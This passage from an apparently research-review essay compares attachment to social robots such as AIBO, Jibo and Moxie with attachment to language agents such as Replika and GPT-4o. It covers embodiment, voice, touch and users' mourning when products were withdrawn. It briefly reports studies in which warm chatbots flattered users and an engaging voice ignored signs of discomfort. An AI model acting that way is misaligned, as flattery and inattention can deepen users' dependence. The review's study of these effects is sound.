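People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This doesn't mean the personal conversations harmed them, because their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had a single session, while the policy debaters' was a little better. The researchers suggest that the personal conversations took up time people could have spent on something more beneficial. But they did not randomly assign people to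 the month-long trial or the single session, and every group talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether a month of talking to an AI is better or worse than not talking to one.

### Does responsiveness carry over?

The effect of responsiveness is a stronger candidate for carrying over from robots to language agents than the effect of a name or a plea, because the robot and AI studies measured unusually similar outcomes. Students in Birnbaum's study rated whether the robot was aware of what they were thinking and feeling, and Kirk's participants rated almost the same statement about the AI. In both studies, a more responsive manner raised these ratings and made people want more of the machine's company. Similarly, in the loneliness experiments, the caring companion made people feel far more heard than the unemotional assistant.

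The comparison is imperfect because Kirk's warm models did much more than respond. They also joked, flattered and claimed to have a life of their own, whereas Travis only nodded and sympathised. Some of the 6 extra points of separation distress may come from these other behaviours. In the robot experiments, Birnbaum and colleagues also didn't measure attachment, such as whether participants would miss Travis.

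The robot studies also could not have shown how the effect of responsiveness changes over time. Only ten of the 30 studies in Mitchell and Jeon's review lasted a month or longer, and many, including Birnbaum's experiments, took less than a day. Laban's five-week study was long enough, but it had no unresponsive Pepper for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have warmed to one too, as they did to the cold AI.

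Kirk and colleagues' research suggests that a single session can miss effects of an AI's warmth that appear over a month. Among people who had only one session, warmth did not affect whether they said goodbye to the AI or whether they wanted an AI companion a month later. In the month-long trial it affected both, and people said goodbye most often to moderately warm models. Daily conversations with a warm model also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, which a single conversation did not.

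## How much do a voice and a body add?

The most serious objection to predicting attachment to language agents from attachment to robots is that every robot described so far has a body, and language agents don't. If people grew fond of Roombas and AIBOs mainly because the robots were physical things moving around the home, those attachments are a poor guide to how people will bond with ChatGPT.

Researchers often use "embodiment" to mean that a robot has a physical body, that it is in the same room as the person, or that the person can touch it. A robot on a live video link has a body but isn't in the room. A robot behind glass is in the room but out of reach. An animated robot on a screen only looks as if it has a body. A study that compares a robot on a table with a character on a screen changes all three factors at once, so it can show that the robot had an advantage but not which factors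 produced it.

### On the table or on the screen

*A Simulated Robot versus a Real Robot* (Seo, 2015) tested whether people feel as sorry for a simulated robot as for a physical one. Each participant played Sudoku with NAO, which was controlled by a hidden operator and made small talk during the game. Then its movements became jittery, its voice became distorted, and it said it was afraid of being reset and losing its memory. A bored-looking researcher came in and pretended to press a reset button on the robot's head. About ten seconds later, the robot introduced itself in a different voice and asked for the participant's name.

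Participants then rated their feelings on 24 adjectives, which gave an empathy score between 24 and 120. One group had met the physical robot, and another had met an animated copy on a computer screen. A third had seen a *mixed-reality* copy, which the computer drew into live video of a real table. Both copies moved and spoke like the physical robot.

| Version of the robot | People | Average empathy |
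|---|---|---|
| Physical, loses its memory | 12 | 66 |
| Mixed reality, loses its memory | 13 | 56 |
| On screen, loses its memory | 14 | 55 |
| Physical, nothing bad happens | 12 | 55 |

The physical robot's advantage is only about a tenth of the scale, but the last row makes it look more important. That row comes from an earlier test of the scenario, in which the physical robot stayed well and kept its memory. People felt no more for a simulated robot that lost its memory than for the unharmed physical one. Seo treats this comparison as a question for further research, because she did not design the study to make it.

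The groups were small. The 12 people who saw the physical robot lose its memory and the 12 who had shown in the earlier test that the scenario arouses empathy have identical averages and spreads, so they seem to be the same people. If they were unusually soft-hearted, both results would look stronger than they should.

Nobody touched the robot, so touch can't explain the difference. But the simulated robots looked smaller to participants and lacked the noise of the gears. In Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?*, Seo and her colleagues also wonder whether people are used to seeing bad things happen in virtual worlds. A player who has watched hundreds of game characters die may not be much moved by one more on a screen, but could still become fond of a character he talked to every day.

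Seo had built a fourth version that was much closer to a chatbot. It was text only and described its own movements, like a play script. She dropped it before the experiment because people differ in how vividly they imagine what they read, and because non-native English speakers might have struggled with it.

### Presence and touch

Researchers can separate the effect of a robot's presence from the effect of its body by showing people the same robot over a video link. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge and colleagues had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but when it was in the room they were more likely to carry out an unusual request and gave it more personal space.

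*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experimental works that compared robots in the room, robots on a screen and virtual agents. Robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in the room than on a screen. People responded the same way to a robot on a screen as to a virtual agent. Li concludes that the effect comes from the robot being physically present, rather than from it having a body somewhere.

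This makes some robot findings more relevant to language agents than they first appear. The people in Laban and colleagues' five-week study met Pepper only by video call, so their growing openness with it can't have depended on sharing a room with a robot. If Li is right, they would have opened up as much to an animated Pepper.

Touch is harder to assess. *Are physically embodied social agents better than disembodied social agents?* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 people each. In the first, where people could touch the robot, a physical body made the agent seem more socially present and improved people's opinion of it. In the second, which restricted touch, the body made no difference or had a negative effect. People may expect to be able to touch a robot in front of them and feel let down when they can't.

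This result doesn't fit easily with Seo's, because NAO aroused more empathy than its copies even though nobody touched it. But Lee and colleagues asked for impressions of an agent, while Seo asked for feelings about its misfortune. Lee and colleagues also varied touch only between experiments, so another difference between the experiments may explain their result. In the second experiment, lonely people felt more social presence than others did and responded more positively to the agents. The people most likely to seek out an artificial companion may therefore be the most responsive to one.

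*The virtual and the physical* (Mutlu, 2020) summarises Deng and colleagues' review of 65 studies, which found that people generally preferred physical agents to virtual ones and that physical agents supported people's tasks better. But Mutlu doubts that a body simply strengthens every social response. He describes two experiments in which an animated character and a robot looked away from people at moments modelled on human conversation. People revealed more about themselves to the character when it did this, but not to the robot. Looking up before answering made the robot seem more thoughtful, but not the character.

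He suggests that people treat a character on a screen as part of a scripted play, but approach a robot as they might an unfamiliar animal, trying to work out what it wants. He accepts that flaws in the experiments could also explain the differences. But if his explanation is right, a body could make people warier as well as more engaged, and it may not help at all with self-disclosure, which matters a great deal for closeness.

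### Robots against smart speakers

A smart speaker is a more useful comparison than an animated robot, since many people talk to language agents through smart speakers. In Ostrowski, Fu and colleagues (2022), *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces*, 92 people from 34 families, aged 4 to 69, tried three devices together. One was always Jibo, a tabletop social robot that moves as it talks. The others were an Amazon Echo and a Google Home in the first two of the three studies, and two Echo models with screens in the third. In all three studies, people interacted more with Jibo and rated it higher for trustworthiness, emotional engagement and companionship. In the third, the researchers also observed that family members interacted more with each other around Jibo.

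The results are impressively consistent, but they are first impressions of commercial products that differed in much more than their bodies. Jibo had its own voice and personality, and in the first study, personality strongly affected people's opinions of a device. The names differed too. In the third study, people woke the robot with "Hey Jibo" and the least sociable device with "Hey Computer". Ostrowski and colleagues count a name as part of "social embodiment", so they did not set out to measure the effect of the body alone.

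Seaborn, Sekiguchi and colleagues came closer to doing that in *Voice Over Body?* (2022). They built an agent called Bono to run group conversations among older adults, either as a small robot modelled on a wooden Japanese doll or as a smart speaker. Both used the same software and synthetic voice, and each participant met both over four sessions. The results suggest that very talkative people may be better off with the voice alone. Bono's job included stopping people who spoke for too long, so these participants had the most reason to find it annoying. Their preference may have more to do with being interrupted by a robot than with keeping one for company.

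*Talking body* varied voice and body independently, combining a speaker or a humanoid robot with four voices, from less to more human. Both the body and the voice affected how human the agent seemed, and the voice may have had the stronger influence. Neither affected how much people trusted it. But participants only watched the agents on video, which according to Li removes most of a robot's advantage. The comparison therefore favored the voice more than an in-person one would.

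### Loneliness and therapy exercises

For people living with these machines, whether a body makes the machine better company matters more than first impressions. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of older people without dementia. It measured each study's effect as the average fall in loneliness divided by how much the change varied from person to person. The combined effect was 0.48 across four studies of robots and 0.27 across six studies of chatbots, voice assistants and on-screen characters.

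The robots' apparent advantage in reducing loneliness is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.02 to 0.94 for the robots and from 0.17 to 0.37 for the other agents. Based on these intervals, the difference of about 0.2 has a margin of error of nearly 0.5, so the robots could easily be no better, or worse. The effects also come from comparing people before and after they used an agent, with no control group. Loneliness may have fallen because researchers visited, or because people who sign up when they feel especially lonely tend to feel better later anyway. Only one of the 17 studies in the review used a language model, and Satake and colleagues left it out of the calculation because it didn't report the necessary averages.

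In *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026) had 38 university students do exercises from *cognitive behavioural therapy*, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Some students did the exercises with a small robot in a crocheted grey cover, some with a text chatbot, and some on worksheets. The robot and the chatbot used the same language model, GPT-3.5. The exercises were compulsory for eight days and optional for another seven.

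Over the 15 days, psychological distress fell significantly among students with the robot and those with worksheets, but not among those with the chatbot. Anxiety also fell significantly during a session on more days in the robot group than in the other two groups combined. These results seem to clearly favor the body, since the robot and the chatbot used the same model and instructions.

But the robot also spoke each reply in a woman's voice before the text appeared on the screen, while the chatbot replied only in text. All the students typed their answers. The robot's head also rose and fell slowly, as if breathing, to encourage students to breathe slowly too. The advantage could come from the voice, the breathing or the robot's presence on the desk. To find out, Kian and colleagues would have needed another group whose laptop read the replies aloud in the same voice, and perhaps one with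 a robot that sat still.

The worksheets reduced distress without any voice, body or conversation, so it is doubtful that companionship made the difference. The groups were also so small that a significant fall in one and not in another is weak evidence that the two differed. The distress scores don't show whether students bonded with the robot.

### A voice without a body

Language agents had voices long before most people could have a language agent in a robot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that tested what a voice adds. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a "neutral" voice or an "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

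Their measure of *emotional dependence* covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, so it comes fairly close to measuring a bond. They also measured problematic use. The table gives the differences from text at the end of the trial, adjusted for people's starting scores and daily time spent using the chatbot.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
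| Minutes of use a day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness (scale of 1–4) | – | –0.04 | –0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | – | –0.07 | –0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | – | –0.03 | –0.04 |
| Chatbot messages showing empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |

People spent more time with the voices than with text, but among people who spent the same amount of time, those who used the voices were less lonely and less dependent. These differences were statistically significant but tiny. Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 after the first week, so the trial provides little evidence about people who become deeply dependent.

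The voices' advantages over text shrank as daily use increased. Longer use was associated with less socialising and more problematic use with the neutral voice than with text. In every condition, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use. But people chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more for that reason, so these patterns don't show that heavy use caused these outcomes.

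Voices led people to use the chatbot for longer, and this extra time may account for part of a voice's effect. Adjusting for time leaves out that part, because it compares people who spent equal time with voice and text. If extra time makes people more dependent, a voice could increase dependence overall even if it is harmless minute for minute.

#### Why text did not produce weaker bonds

The trial also did not test the sound of a voice alone, because the model's manner differed between the text and voice conditions. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the model with the engaging voice had instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. With the neutral voice, it had to be "formal, composed, and efficient" whatever the user was feeling. Text users got ChatGPT's default manner,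 which nobody in the trial heard spoken aloud.

The words therefore differed as well as the sound. The text chatbot showed empathy and validated people's feelings more often than either voice did, and people who typed revealed more about themselves. In 14 per cent of its messages, the engaging voice ignored signs that a user was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with 3 per cent for text. Fang and colleagues think this may be because people can be interrupted before they finish a thought in a spoken conversation. The experiments on responsiveness suggest that people become attached when they are answered with understanding, which would make the slightly higher dependence with text less surprising.

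One result doesn't fit that explanation well. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the engaging voice showed empathy much more often than the neutral one, but people were, if anything, slightly less dependent on it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, warmer models produced more separation distress. The two trials used different measures, though, and Fang and colleagues' participants scored so low on dependence at the start that a difference between the voices would have been hard to detect.

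They offer two other reasons why text might be so effective. Typing is more private than talking aloud, particularly when other people are around. A reader can also imagine whichever voice and personality she likes best, while a spoken reply imposes one on her. An exploratory result offers some evidence that an imposed voice can matter. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended the trial lonelier and more dependent than others, by 0.17 and 0.16 points. These differences are larger than those between voice and text, and they are worth testing properly because the researchers assigned the male-sounding and female-sounding voices at random.

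*If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) reports a similar concern about bodies. The researchers recruited 17 people from online communities for AI companions. Twelve called their companion a close friend, and five called it a romantic partner. For three weeks, participants photographed everyday situations in which they talked to their companion or wished they could. The researchers then used AI to add the companion to these scenes, as it might appear through mixed-reality glasses, and interviewed participants about the pictures.

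Participants expected a visible companion to feel more present and emotionally available. They also thought it could intrude on them, expose a private relationship to other people and leave less to the imagination. They were only imagining a virtual body, and might feel differently after a month with one. But all of them had formed close relationships with companions that existed only on their devices, so they didn't need a body in the room to form one, and they might not want it.

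### What touch might add

Touch is the one thing that a voice or picture cannot replace. Khan and Blagrove approach touch through *regulation*, the ways a close partner steadies a person's body. For example, someone facing a threat tends to react less strongly when holding a partner's hand than when holding a stranger's. A machine could in principle have several such effects, but each would require the machine to do or be something different.

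| Effect on the person's body | What the machine must supply | Does it depend on touch? |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker stress response and faster recovery | Replies that fit what the person does | No |
| Less pain or fear of pain | Its presence, and contact if it has a body | Partly |
| Movement, speech or heartbeat falling into step | Turn-taking, tone of voice, gestures | No |
| Steadier temperature and sleep | Responsive warmth and constant presence | Yes |

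This is why Khan and Blagrove expect a language model to have the same effects as a robot people can't touch, and expect a robot they can touch to differ only where contact matters. If they are right, a language agent could calm people in nearly all the ways a robot does, but not through fur or warmth.

The prediction is about which effects occur, not how strong they are. Khan and Blagrove also say that a physical body amplifies effects that don't need touch, such as the weaker stress response. A robot that people can't touch could therefore calm them twice as much as a phone does without contradicting the prediction. Seo's finding that people empathised more with a physical NAO doesn't contradict it either, partly because this is a difference in strength and partly because empathy for a robot isn't an effect of the robot on a person's body.

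Khan and Blagrove also treat language models as a single case, whether they use text or speech. But a voice can slow down when the user does and soften its tone, which text can't do. Khan and Blagrove's own list of things that help two partners synchronize includes tone of voice. This effect may therefore depend on whether a machine uses text or voice, rather than on whether people can touch it.

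Testing the prediction would take a longer and more physical experiment than any described above. Researchers could give people the same language model for several weeks in one of five forms:

- text on a phone
- a voice on a phone
- an animated character with that voice
- a robot behind a clear screen
- the same robot within reach, responding to touch

Participants would then go through a standard stress task, once with their own agent, once with an identical agent that had never interacted with them, and once alone. Khan and Blagrove recommend measuring the stress hormone cortisol in people's saliva, or using heart-rate and skin sensors if a laboratory can't do that. To test effects on pain, researchers could apply harmless heat to the skin and compare how much it hurts with and without the robot's touch. Sleep trackers could record effects at night.

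The prediction would fail if the robot behind the screen weakened people's stress response and the voice on the phone had no effect, or if touch changed something that shouldn't depend on it. Confirming the prediction would be harder, because it is mostly that groups will show the same effects. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so researchers would need enough people to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

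The identical agent is important because touch may calm people even without a bond. Khan and Blagrove describe a study by Imamura and colleagues that included contact with a robot, in which cortisol fell both in people who owned one and in people who didn't. A warm, soft robot may soothe almost anyone who holds it, as a hot bath would. If so, a language agent would lack a source of comfort, but not necessarily a source of attachment.

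### Effects that need a body

Comfort through touch needs a body. People seem to sympathize more with a machine in trouble, comply more with its odd requests and form a better first impression of it when it is in the room with them, though they also respond to machines on a screen. In experiments, language agents have made people feel heard, less lonely for a while and sad to stop talking, so these effects don't require a body.

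None of these experiments compared a robot that needs upkeep, like the ones soldiers and Roomba owners looked after, with one that doesn't. A body might matter for lasting bonds mainly because people have to maintain it, and participants had nothing to maintain when they chatted with a robot on a laboratory table for 15 minutes.

Most of the experiments also gave people equal access to the robot and the alternative, which people don't have in daily life. A robot may make a stronger impression in each conversation, but it stays at home, while people take their phones to work, on the bus and to bed. Researchers could give people the same language model for several months, either in a robot at home or on a phone, then take it away and see which group minds more.

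## Do people mourn a language agent as they mourn a robot?

Companies have withdrawn both robots and language agents from people who were fond of them. These withdrawals were not experiments, so the machines, the users and the amount of warning all differed at once. But withdrawal by the company is the only kind of loss that both robot owners and users of language agents have experienced outside the laboratory. Both groups could also blame the maker, unlike the soldiers who lost a robot to a bomb.

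### Robots that outlived their support

*Japanese hold funerals for robot dogs, after Sony lets them die* (Griffin, 2015) reports that Sony stopped making the AIBO in 2006 but went on repairing it until July 2014. By then its repair "clinic" had run out of spare parts, according to *Japan's Robots*. The dogs still worked until a part broke, so an owner might have years to get used to the idea of losing one. National Geographic describes owners swapping tips on how to care for their dogs without Sony's help. When a dog did break, its owner could turn to A-Fun, a repair company founded by former Sony employee Nobuyuki Norimatsu, which received requests from all over Japan.

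The temple funerals grew from 19 AIBOs in early 2015 to 114 in April 2018, and A-Fun had by then held funerals for about 800, according to The Jakarta Post (2018). Each of the 114 wore a tag showing which family it had belonged to. The Inquirer reports that one owner wrote of crying when they decided to say goodbye, and asked A-Fun to use the dog to help other AIBOs. Norimatsu described the funeral as returning a dog's soul to its owner.

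The letters are touching, but 800 dogs are only about half a per cent of the 150,000 that Sony sold. The priest who led the services also believes that everything has a bit of soul, so a prayer for a robot need not imply an unusual attachment to it.

Jibo, the tabletop robot that families compared with smart speakers, depended on a company's servers. An investment firm bought its maker's assets in November 2018 and kept the servers running, but the updates stopped and the service began to malfunction, as Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* recounts. In March 2019, some owners found a new menu item called "Goodbye". When they pressed it, Jibo announced that its servers would soon be turned off, thanked them for having it around and danced. Former employees had created the farewell over a weekend, according to Xconomy's *Jibo's Last Dance, and the Social Robot's Hope for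 the Afterlife*. They kept it simple enough to store in the robot's memory so that it would work without the servers.

Moxie, a foot-tall blue robot that taught children social skills, also ran on its maker's servers. In December 2024 the maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied told families that Moxie would probably stop working within days, that nobody could run it without the company's servers, and that they would get no refund. It also supplied a letter to help parents explain the news to their children. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* reports that some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees and others wanted the company to publish its software.

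In *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied then offered owners software for running the robot from home, something it had previously said was impossible. It gave them until the end of January to install a necessary update, and its only customer support was links to a Reddit forum and a video. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) regard this as damage control that was too technical and too late for most families. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the shutdown left parents to handle both the repairs and their children's feelings.

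Videos of children sobbing over Moxie spread widely, but they can't show how common such distress was. Yang and colleagues searched three social media platforms and found 11 separate videos about the shutdown. They chose four that showed distressed children and played them to 72 American adults, who split almost evenly over whether somebody should keep the service going. This is evidence about public opinion, but nobody seems to have followed a group of Moxie families to learn how many of the children grieved, or for how long.

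### Companions that changed or vanished

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, abruptly removed the app's erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. Replika still worked, and each companion kept its name and face, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

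Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely in September 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had a week's warning. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. They had used the app for nearly 17 hours a week on average. Most described the loss as a death, some literally and others as a metaphor. Many prepared for the shutdown together with their companion, and most saved its persona to recreate it on another service. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University's iSchool.

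GPT-4o's users lost access to it twice. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, which hurt the company's relations with people who wanted to keep the model.

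Governments can end these relationships too. On 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence", and two large assistants, Qwen and Doubao, dropped their companion features the same day. Qwen shut its features down immediately. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, but some users doubted that the characters would be the same after the move, according to Sixth Tone.

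### Measuring mourning

*Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to measure these reactions. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each company's update with the 30 days after. They classed every post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and looked for mentions of loss and mental health. The figures below come from Boles.

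| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Removed erotic roleplay without warning | Announced and launched GPT-5 |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Sadness and anger about loss rose in both forums, but rose more among Replika's users. De Freitas and his colleagues attribute the difference to Replika's focus on intimacy. This explanation is plausible, though Replika's users also had no warning, and some had paid for what they lost.

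The sudden rise in negative posts almost certainly had to do with the updates. It is harder to tell whether regular posters became unhappy or whether the posts came from unhappy users who had not posted before. De Freitas reports that users who described the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for the version from before the updates. The loss may have harmed them, but people who were already struggling may also have relied on the chatbot more and written more openly about their distress.

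A survey in the same study addresses whether users were grieving or just annoyed, which the forum posts leave unclear. Active Replika users estimated how disappointed they would be to lose their companion and how much they would mourn it, then did the same for a pet and for other things they liked, including apps, brands, game characters, voice assistants and cars. They expected to mourn Replika more than any other technology, though less than the pet, but they expected no more disappointment than for the other items. If Replika were simply a product they valued highly, they should have expected unusual disappointment as well.

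This is the study's most useful result, but it has two limits. Participants predicted how they would feel about a loss that had not happened, and people often overestimate how badly an event will affect them. The list also included no robots. An AIBO owner might well have ranked the robot dog close to a real one, so the survey doesn't show that people mourn a language agent more than a robot.

De Freitas and his colleagues also ran controlled experiments and found that an update causes separation distress, beyond disappointment, when it disrupts people's sense that the AI is still the same one. Replika's and ChatGPT's real updates changed both the quality of the service and the apparent identity of the agent, so it is hard to tell from those cases alone which change caused the distress. The experimental finding also fits what users wrote, that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone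 else". An app that only became slower would presumably irritate people without making them grieve.

Few ChatGPT users seem likely to grieve in this way, and the people who mourned GPT-4o were probably unusual among its users. When De Freitas and his colleagues asked users how close they felt to various people and products, Replika users placed their companion above everyone except close family, while ChatGPT users placed the assistant below every human relationship on the list.

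### A small body of research

In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 14 studies that met their criteria, out of 1,450 records. They conclude, with many qualifications, that losing a companion or having it altered may affect people in ways that resemble a breakup or *disenfranchised grief*, which is grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. For example, someone who cries over a chatbot may expect ridicule rather than the condolences a widow would get.

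The review rates 13 of the 14 studies as high quality, but this rating measures how well each study carried out its design. Even well-conducted interviews can't establish what caused someone's distress. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues say the reports of anxiety, depression and withdrawal come mostly from what users wrote or told interviewers, not from clinical diagnoses. They call for studies that follow people over time and use validated questionnaires.

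Many of the 14 studies are not about actual loss. The review itself classifies three as concerning people whose companion was still working normally. Several others deal with everyday glitches or content filters, and only Banks followed users through the permanent closure of their app. The review files one large survey under shutdowns, although the survey asked 7,027 people in four countries about chatbots in general. That survey is still informative because it did not recruit from fan forums. In it, 35 per cent of people reported missing their chatbot after several days, and 50 per cent did so for social chatbots. Missing a chatbot is much milder than mourning it, but the feeling is evidently not confined to a few enthusiasts.

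### Something that still answers to its name

The withdrawals differed in what users had left afterwards and whether they could do anything about it.

| Machine | What failed or changed | What the user still had | Chance of getting it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO | Parts, one dog at a time | The dog | Good, while other dogs could supply parts |
| Jibo | Servers | The robot and a recorded farewell | Poor without new servers |
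| Moxie | Servers | The robot | Fair, for owners who could install the software |
| Replika | The companion's behaviour | A companion with the same name and face | Only if Luka relented |
| Soulmate | The whole service | Whatever the user had saved | A copy on another service |
| GPT-4o | The model behind the chat | The same app and old chats, with a new model | Only if OpenAI relented, or as an imitation |

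A broken AIBO leaves a body that no longer does anything, whereas a language agent may still answer to the companion's name after an update but no longer seem to be the companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, recounts that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Psychologists use the term *ambiguous loss* for cases in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. Relatives of a person with dementia may feel it, because they are losing someone they still see every day.

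People who are unsure whether a companion is gone for good have a reason to keep trying to restore it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts on endings and found that many users regarded the companion as separate from the company's model. On this view, the companion might still be intact behind the new restrictions, and the right prompt or an upload of old chats might bring it back. One user repeatedly tried to restore a companion, knowing that it would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. Poonsiriwong and colleagues contrast users who kept trying with those who saw the loss as final and tended to accept it. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, because their summary table also lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response to permanent loss.

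AIBO owners also tried to repair what they had lost, but a mechanical repair clearly succeeds or fails. Either a technician replaces the faulty joint and the robot dog walks, or no part exists and it doesn't. Someone trying to restore a companion through prompts has no such test, because its replies may sound right one evening and wrong the next.

A hosted agent also disappears for everyone at once. AIBOs broke over many years, so their owners grieved, if at all, at different times. GPT-4o's users lost it within hours of each other and could say so together under the hashtag #keep4o. If the same number of people had lost it at random over a decade, they might have grieved just as much without anyone writing about it. The scale of the outcry is a poor measure of how strongly each user felt.

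Users can also petition the company, because it can reverse its decision. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025 and found that many treated the choice of model as a right. Of the posts that mentioned losing this choice, 28 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Protest and mourning were thus partly separate reactions to the same event. The protest led OpenAI to restore the model, whereas a campaign could not have supplied Sony's missing spare parts so quickly.

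Lai also noticed that few users talked about moving their companion elsewhere, unlike the Soulmate users in Banks's study. One GPT-4o user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that people who tie a companion's identity to one company's model have no option but to protest. But she studied the first days after an unexpected loss, when getting GPT-4o back still seemed possible. By February 2026, some users were building their own versions. As long as people have some hope of keeping a companion where it is, they may believe it can't be moved.

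### Grief or a complaint?

In principle, researchers could separate grief from annoyance by asking whether users would accept a good replacement, but the withdrawals seldom allow a clean test. The posts express both. In Lai's collection, 27 per cent expressed a personal tie to GPT-4o and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with 6 per cent doing both. Nearly 60 per cent gave no reason that fitted her categories. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, quotes a user who cried all morning over a lost bond and another who found the new model's performance uneven.

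*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the #keep4o protest as grief over a replaced attachment figure, not as a rational assessment of what the new model could do. But the two are hard to separate when people valued the old model's warmth. Users complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold, and according to Boles, the August update reportedly did make ChatGPT colder. A person who asks for the warmer model back could be mourning a friend or simply prefer the old product, as some drinkers did when Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985.

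A blind comparison would help show whether people who miss an old model want its style back or are mourning a particular companion. Researchers could have them talk to the old model and to a newer one trained to imitate its manner, and reveal which is which only afterward. People who only want the old style should be content with a good imitation even after learning what it is, while those mourning a particular companion might enjoy the imitation at first and reject it once they know.

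Robot owners' motives are also unclear. A family that pays to repair an AIBO may love the dog or may want a working toy, and parents who asked Embodied for a refund may have been responding to their child's distress, the money they had spent, or both. Talk of death isn't clear evidence of grief for a companion either. Yang and colleagues note that people mourned on social media for Opportunity, NASA's Mars rover, as well as for Jibo. Hardly any of the rover's mourners had ever been near it, so they can't have been missing a companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who spoke of a chatbot's "death" sometimes believed they could reverse it, and one reported having partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini.

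### The people who post

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak up. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort a much larger set of 61,846 posts, but collected them by searching for #keep4o, a hashtag that people happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use. These posts can show what GPT-4o's defenders valued, but not what share of its users they were.

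Even the number of posts can be misleading. Poonsiriwong and colleagues refer to more than 80,000 posts about endings in five forums, which a language model picked out of about 308,000. When two of the researchers read a random sample of 500 posts, they found that only 10 per cent concerned endings, which would imply a total of about 31,000. The model selected 68 posts from the same sample, and 27 of them were not about endings.

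OpenAI reported that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January 2026, which suggests that most people accepted the change. The figure probably understates users' loyalty, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users. De Freitas told Boles that he expected the average person to react too, though less strongly than forum users.

The evidence on robots is also biased toward owners who mourned, because journalists covered the AIBO funerals and not the owners who had put their robots away years earlier. Unusually, researchers know more about language agents than about robots here. No one has done a before-and-after analysis of a robot's withdrawal like the one for Replika, or surveyed robot owners about how much they expected to mourn.

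### What carries over, and what is new

The general forecast from robots was right, at least for devoted users. When a company withdraws a robot or a language agent, some users grieve, describe the loss as a death, hold ceremonies and try hard to get theirs back. Soulmate's users held digital funerals, so even funerals don't require a physical body. Whether the grief is equally strong is unknown. To find out, researchers could give AIBO owners the survey that Replika's users answered, with both a robot and a companion app on the list.

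The AIBO offers no precedent for a companion that changes but remains available. Jibo and Moxie come closer because they relied on a company's servers, and so their owners depended on that company's finances. But when those servers stopped, the robots stopped conversing, and a child could see that something had happened to Moxie. Replika's users discovered the change in the middle of a conversation. Relationships with AI companions also have no natural endpoint, which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats as a possible source of harm, alongside the risk that a company discontinues the product. A robot dog wears out, and its owner can see the end coming in a stiff leg or a weak battery, but a language agent shows no sign of age, so its end nearly always results from somebody's decision.

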